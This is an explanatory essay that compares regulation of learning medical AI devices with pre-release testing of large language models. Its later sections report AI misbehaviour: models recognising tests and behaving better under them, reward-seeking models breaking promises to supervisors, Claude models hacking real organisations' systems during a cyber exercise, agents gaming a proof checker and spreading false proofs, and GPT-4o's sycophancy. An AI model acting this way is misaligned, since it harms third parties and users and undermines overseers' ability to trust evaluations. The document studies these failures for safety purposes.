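In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that covered risk assessment, testing before approval and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains a diagnosis would rank low on independence, and one that orders medication by itself would rank high on both scales. The Chamber, a business group, supports the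 general approach but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products. The FDA paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

Broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, including monitoring after release, has been in draft since January 2025. In April 2026, the head of the FDA's device center said it planned to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reported. In October, AI was again among the agency's guidance priorities (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

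### Germany and the European Union

Germany ties public payment for health apps to evidence of benefit. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe apps from an official directory, and public health insurers pay for them. An app with good evidence can get a permanent listing. One with only promising early data can get a provisional listing for up to a year, which the authorities can extend by up to another year. During that time, the maker must complete a study comparing people who use the app with people who don't. If the study fails to show a benefit, the app leaves the directory, as several have.

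The scheme also requires makers to tell the authorities about significant changes to a listed app. A law passed in 2024 added regular reporting on how much patients use each app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health. The same law tied part of the price to results.

Provisional listing gives patients early access, but insurers may spend a year or two paying for an app that turns out not to work. The required study also relies on volunteers, as other app trials do, so a positive result shows that the app can help people who volunteer. Data from ordinary use show whether other patients open it.

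The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires makers to collect and analyze data on a device's quality, performance and safety for as long as it is in use. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died or many people are at risk. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious problems. Many makers must also follow patients' results, but they don't have to include a comparison group.

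### Is continued learning a form of research?

Some bioethicists argue that letting a medical product keep learning from its patients is research on them, and that those patients deserve the protections of research subjects. Developers who train a model on patient data before release are doing research, they say, and the same activity doesn't become ordinary care just because the product is on sale. Each patient would usually get the same benefit today from a locked version, so the learning mainly serves future patients and the company.

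Software that keeps learning from patients' data gives its maker interests that can conflict with theirs. People with rare conditions supply especially useful data, so a company may be tempted to promote the product to them even if they don't need it. The model can also learn something false. If it pools everyone's data, an update may suit most users but make the product worse for a minority who helped to train it. If continued learning is research, an ethics board should review it, and patients should normally give consent.

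The argument does not apply to a product that learns about one patient solely to treat that patient. If the prompting apps went on general sale, HeartSteps' learning could count as care because it is separate for each person, while Oralytics' learning would count as research because it pools data across users.

The main objection to requiring ethics review and written consent for every retraining is that it would make routine improvement unworkable. Hospitals constantly learn from their records without asking each patient to sign a form. Under such a requirement, some makers would stop improving their products, leaving patients with older, less accurate versions. The people who consent may also differ from those who don't, so the model would learn from a less representative group. On this view, the amount of oversight should depend on an activity's risk, whatever the activity is called.

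Defenders of the research view reply that ethics boards can already waive written consent when the risk is low, which narrows the disagreement. Retraining the wristband's exercise counter on existing recordings doesn't expose anyone to a new treatment, so a light review seems enough. An algorithm that deliberately varies what it does to people to learn from the results is much closer to an experiment, so the case for asking for their consent first is stronger.

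One compromise is to let the product learn only from people who agree to take part, then release the result to everyone else as a locked update. This would fit a US change plan well, because the maker could test the new version before releasing it. But a prompting app would learn a rule that suits volunteers, which may not suit other users.

### What each rule can detect

| Rule | Drift | Dropout | Rare harm | A benefit that was never there |
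|---|---|---|---|---|
| US change plan | At updates, and between them if the maker monitors results | If the maker tracks use | Mainly through reports after release | Not by comparing versions |
| EU monitoring | If the maker can check outputs against correct answers | If the maker tracks use | If someone recognizes and reports it | Only if follow-up includes a comparison group |
| German app scheme | Partly, from data on use and health | Yes, from data on use | Unlikely in the required study | Yes, if the study is sound |
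| Research oversight | Depends on the study | Depends on the study | Depends on its size and length | Only with a comparison group |

Technical faults are often the easiest problems to find. Staff monitoring Oralytics, for example, noticed that few participants had any prompts scheduled. Drift takes more work to assess. A company can easily see that its users have become older, but it needs correct answers for at least a sample of cases to learn whether its software now makes more mistakes.

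Dropout can hide a decline in an app's performance. Suppose half of an app's users gain 8 points and the other half gain 2, for an average of 5. An update then makes the app 1 point worse for everyone, and half of the users who were gaining 2 points quit. For every 50 people who now gain 7 points, 25 gain 1, so the average the company tracks is still (50 × 7 + 25 × 1) ÷ 75 = 5, even though every remaining user is worse off. Counting everyone who started would reveal the loss of users, and following the same people before and after the update would reveal the loss of benefit.

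Large numbers of users help reveal rare harm. If a device injures 1 in 5,000 users, a trial with 200 users has about a 4% chance of including at least one case, while 50,000 customers would include about ten. Ten unusual injuries, such as burns from a battery, would probably attract attention. But if the device caused ten extra heart attacks in a group that would have had 500 anyway, the increase would be well within the ordinary variation of about 22 either way, and nobody examining a single case could tell whether the device had caused it. This is why it took a randomized trial, SERVE-HF, to find the extra deaths with adaptive ventilators that were already on the market.

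### Why monitoring needs a comparison group

A benefit that never existed is harder still to detect, because nothing has to change or go wrong. What a company sees in its users is

change observed = effect of the product + change that would have happened anyway

Suppose depression scores fall by an average of 5 points among 100,000 users of an app. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 6, the margin of error is only about 0.04 points. But the app may have caused all 5 points or none of them, since natural recovery and regression to the mean also lower scores. Adding users makes the estimate of the average drop more precise, but it doesn't separate the app's effect from these other causes.

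A company can fairly measure the difference between two versions by randomly giving an update to half its users, but this doesn't show whether either version works. If the new version does no better than the old one, both may work equally well or neither may work. A US change plan has the same limit when it compares new versions only with the original device, because the conclusion then depends on the evidence that the original works.

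To establish the benefit itself, some people must go without the product or get something else, and they should be chosen at random. The Sichuan hospital experiment showed that this can be done without the usual procedures of a trial. For example, an insurer could offer a provisionally listed app to a random half of eligible patients first and to the rest six months later. Offering the second group another treatment in the meantime would avoid the weaknesses of a waiting list. The analysis would have to include everyone in both groups.

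## Testing general AI models before release

General AI models, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a much wider range of uses than a medical app. They answer health questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. No trial could include everything people will ask of them, so developers combine exams, staged situations and short live trials. They have run into versions of all three problems that make home use differ from medical trials.

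### What developers test

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks for a new ChatGPT model at the time. The model answered prepared questions on math, coding and general conversation. Experienced staff chatted with it to see whether its replies felt right. Safety tests covered malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. For the most advanced models, specialists checked whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and testers inside and outside the company tried to provoke failures (red teaming). Finally, a small number of users received the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people rate and use them. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while tests for deception and made-up facts were used mainly to track progress.

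Developers also run alignment audits, which look for unintended behavior, such as deceiving users. In an automated audit, one AI model sets up a situation and plays the people in it, and a grader scores what the tested model does. Developers publish the results in a system card, a long report released with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) found no new concerning alignment properties and repeated the company's assessment that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk.

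### Can a model tell a test from real use?

People in a trial know they are in one because they signed a consent form. A model has only the text in front of it, but that text often gives the test away. Researchers call the ability to notice this evaluation awareness. (Words like "notice" and "believe" are shorthand here for patterns in what a model writes and does.)

Needham and colleagues (2025) measured this ability by giving nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

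*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarizes those results and tests how well 12 newer models can tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models each did best in their family. The scores depend partly on the method, since questions chosen for one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08. All the models also rated real transcripts as more natural when a Claude model had written the replies, so they were responding partly to writing style.

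OpenAI could make a cleaner comparison because it has records of real ChatGPT use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from six kinds of standard test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabeled often came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

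These percentages show how well a model can recognize tests when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking does not reveal whether the model recognized the test while answering it. GPT-5.2 labeled 99.9% of competition math problems in one set as tests, but mentioned grading or oversight in its written reasoning on only 1.5% of them. Written reasoning can miss recognition, however, because a model may respond to a cue without mentioning it. The share of tests that a model recognizes as it works probably lies between the two figures.

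Remarks about being tested appear most often in a model's output when the test concerns its own conduct. Statements that it was probably in an alignment test appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning 27% of the time in tests for scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge, compared with 0.02% in real conversations. According to Li and colleagues, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

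### Does recognizing a test change behavior?

Tests can still predict a model's behavior elsewhere if the model recognizes every test but behaves the same way in both settings. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognizing a test from acting on it, and cites two studies in which the effect on behavior was usually small. Sheshadri and colleagues looked for a compliance gap, a difference in how readily a model goes along with requests depending on whether it appears to be observed. The gap exceeded 1% in only 5 of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues found that behavior changed little when models said they were in a test.

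The effect is larger in some models. In a technique called steering, researchers weaken the internal signals that go with recognizing a test and then see what the model does. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely in some cases to take harmful actions in scenes designed to tempt it. So some of its good behavior in those tests seems to have depended on recognizing them as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to say whether a new model was aligned because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

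A test could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The model may behave well because it treats the test as graded, or badly because it treats the test as a simulation in which no one can be hurt.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) directly changed the beliefs of versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In such a run, an automatic grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

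The experiment separated them in three steps:

1. Make two copies of the same version of the model.
2. Train one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. Train the other copy on documents implying the reverse.
3. Give both copies a coding task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The team used documents because a model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In a version from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

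The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so it apparently already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted. These were unfinished models without safety training, and the results don't show how often any product would break a promise. But they show that continued training can make a model's behavior depend more on what it expects a grader to reward. A high score on an honesty test is weak evidence that such a model is honest elsewhere, because it may be honest only where it expects honesty to score well.

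### Test exercises on the real internet

In 2026, several Claude models treated real computer systems as part of a test. Anthropic had hired an outside company, Irregular, to build cybersecurity exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. On July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins at real organizations. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, it found a fourth that the review had missed.

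In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a widely used public software library. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security scanners, installed it, and one leaked a password that the model used to enter a real company's database. In its reasoning, the model kept describing all this as a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

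In its September assessment, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have known better. It showed each piece of evidence from the run to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly said so only 1% of the time. The team also replayed both runs from key moments after changing what the model had just read:

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
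|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | Said it might be real in 88% of replays instead of about 11%, but acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that this was a live system on the public internet | Stopped trying to publish the package by the original route, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | Approached the real system in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
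| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Approached it in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | Approached it in none |

*Results from Anthropic's replays of the two incidents.*

So a mistaken belief does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. It went ahead about as often when it said the system might be real, and stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. But the replays started from a record in which the model was already pursuing its plan, which may have made it more likely to continue. A further experiment supports this possibility. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

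Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own test. The model again took unauthorized actions on live systems.

### Why the audits missed it

In the standard audit before release, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's misaligned behavior as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. After the incidents, it tested both models in a situation the audit had left out, a simulated exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving someone, in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8.

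Reweighting can't correct this distribution shift because the audit, like the cervical screening trial, left out a whole type of case. The runs that went wrong also lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and a test that ends after a few exchanges can't show whether a model forgets an instruction later.

The audit also played a part in choosing between two versions of Mythos 5 during training. Anthropic had trained one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Because the test was too imprecise to settle the choice, employees' preference decided it. They found the version without the exercises much more pleasant to use in ordinary work, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises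 a mistake.

The 82% is not a forecast for ordinary use either. The automated auditor tries to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often people give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. The models in the incidents also ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In every harmful run of the new exercise, the model's output had in some way correctly identified the situation as fake. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm in 31% and 33% of runs, again only after concluding they were in a simulation. Anthropic can't tell how much of this behavior would carry over to real systems.

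In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Agents alone and in groups

Most tests examine one model at a time, but customers increasingly run many agents together, and bad behavior can spread among them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how this happened among agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. The system saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

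An example with invented numbers shows what such spread could do to a forecast. Suppose ten agents work one after another and each can see what the earlier ones did. Alone, each would cheat 2% of the time. Once any agent has cheated, each later one does so 90% of the time. The chance that agent number k cheats is then

0.98ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.02 + (1 − 0.98ᵏ⁻¹) × 0.9

The first part covers the case in which no agent has cheated yet, and the second covers the case in which at least one has. Averaged over the ten agents, the rate is almost 10%, about five times what a test of single agents would predict. Yet about 82% of teams would have no cheating, so a developer who tested two or three teams would probably see nothing wrong.

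Working in a team is a distribution shift because it is a new condition for the agents. It is also a closed loop, because one agent's output becomes part of the next one's input.

It is often hard to tell how strongly such behavior spreads. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* examines a case in which OpenAI agents used a message board to share ways of cheating. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some of them might have cheated without it. Studies of a mental health app face the same difficulty, because heavy users may have differed from light users before they opened it.

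### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT's users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased people at the expense of good advice. It flattered them and also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On Sunday, April 27, the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

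User ratings had entered the model through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that the prompting apps also use. Several reward signals score the model's replies, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In simplified form, with w as the weight on users' approval,

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose an honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval has a weight of 0.1 and quality has the rest, the honest reply wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If approval has a weight of 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. With these same scores, the flattering reply wins whenever the weight on approval is above one third.

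These numbers are invented, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation. It believed that the new signal, together with changes to the model's memory and its use of recent data, had weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

The new model generally did well on the prepared tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the few testers' impressions and released the model.

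The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the update had trained the model to improve. Approval is a surrogate outcome, and a model that has learned to win it will do well on that measure whether or not its advice is any better.

Ratings of single replies also leave out what happens over weeks. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes a statement in which OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users and the company formed a closed loop, in which users' reactions changed the model and the changed model shaped what hundreds of millions of users read and rated. The effect could have grown if OpenAI had kept the update and trained the next one on the new ratings, but the company went back to the earlier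 version.

OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy and said that behavior problems could block a launch even when the ratings were good. It also planned to have volunteers try models before release. A staged release like this shows how people react to a model, which prepared questions cannot show. But volunteers may not resemble other users, and the A/B test had already been a staged release, so adding testers would not have helped much if OpenAI had kept asking them the same question.

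### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to make their test as close to ordinary use as possible. They took ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details, and cut each one off just before a reply. A new model then wrote that reply, and a grader checked it for 20 kinds of bad behavior, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. The team used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would behave badly after release, then ran the same checks on real use to test the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models.

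The new tests largely solved the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. The forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

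Across 60 forecasts for three of the models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of bad behavior are far more common than others, and a forecast that only separated the common kinds from the rare ones would also have a high correlation. It is harder to predict whether a behavior will become more or less common with a new model. For 13 large changes, the simulation got the direction right 12 times. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, got it right 7 times, about as often as guessing would.

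The simulation did less well when compared with simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and its average accuracy was no better. Much of GPT-5.4's behavior had hardly changed, which made the assumption hard to improve on. Among the 11 categories with large changes, the simulation had the smaller error in 8.

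The simulation's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browsing tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations. Since the model and the users were the same, any difference had to come from the artificial setup. The setup explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, changes in what people asked would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

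The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the method and registered new ones after the model came out, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The team later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, which reduced the advantage over both rivals.

Each simulation also stops after one reply. The conversation up to that point is fixed, and much of it records how people responded to an older model. Replaying old conversations might have exposed GPT-4o's flattery if someone had graded for it, but it could not have shown how users would behave after weeks of flattery. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments, but they were forecasting how often a model would give bad replies, not how those replies would affect people.

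Simulations are also unlikely to catch rare failures, as are small medical trials. A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. Developers still need staged tests for such failures, even though a model may recognize that it is being tested.

### How well tests predict ordinary behavior

There is good reason to think that tests work for everyday conversation. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users were volunteers who agreed to share their chats in return for free access, and they were using much older models. Even so, the forecasts for recent models were within a factor of about three of the true rates on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The rates themselves differed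 between behaviors by a factor of up to about 10,000.

Entirely artificial tests can also agree with tests based on real conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had a model judge how often 15 models from four companies misbehaved in the WildChat conversations. Eleven of them also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, which uses invented situations. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

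This is encouraging, but both methods may mostly measure common faults, such as making things up or ignoring instructions. Petri is meant to find rarer and more serious behavior, and a model could rank well overall while doing badly in one unusual situation, as Mythos 5 did.

The forecasts were much worse for six categories of behavior connected with agents' work, such as misstating whether a task was finished. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. An agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs, so a realistic test has to reproduce them without giving an untested model access to the real ones.

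Williams and colleagues made some progress on this using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. A second model imitated the tools' responses, and a third was shown a real session alongside an imitated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model had read-only connections to outside services and could consult records that outside testers seldom have, namely the original session, a copy of the code from that day and past tool responses.
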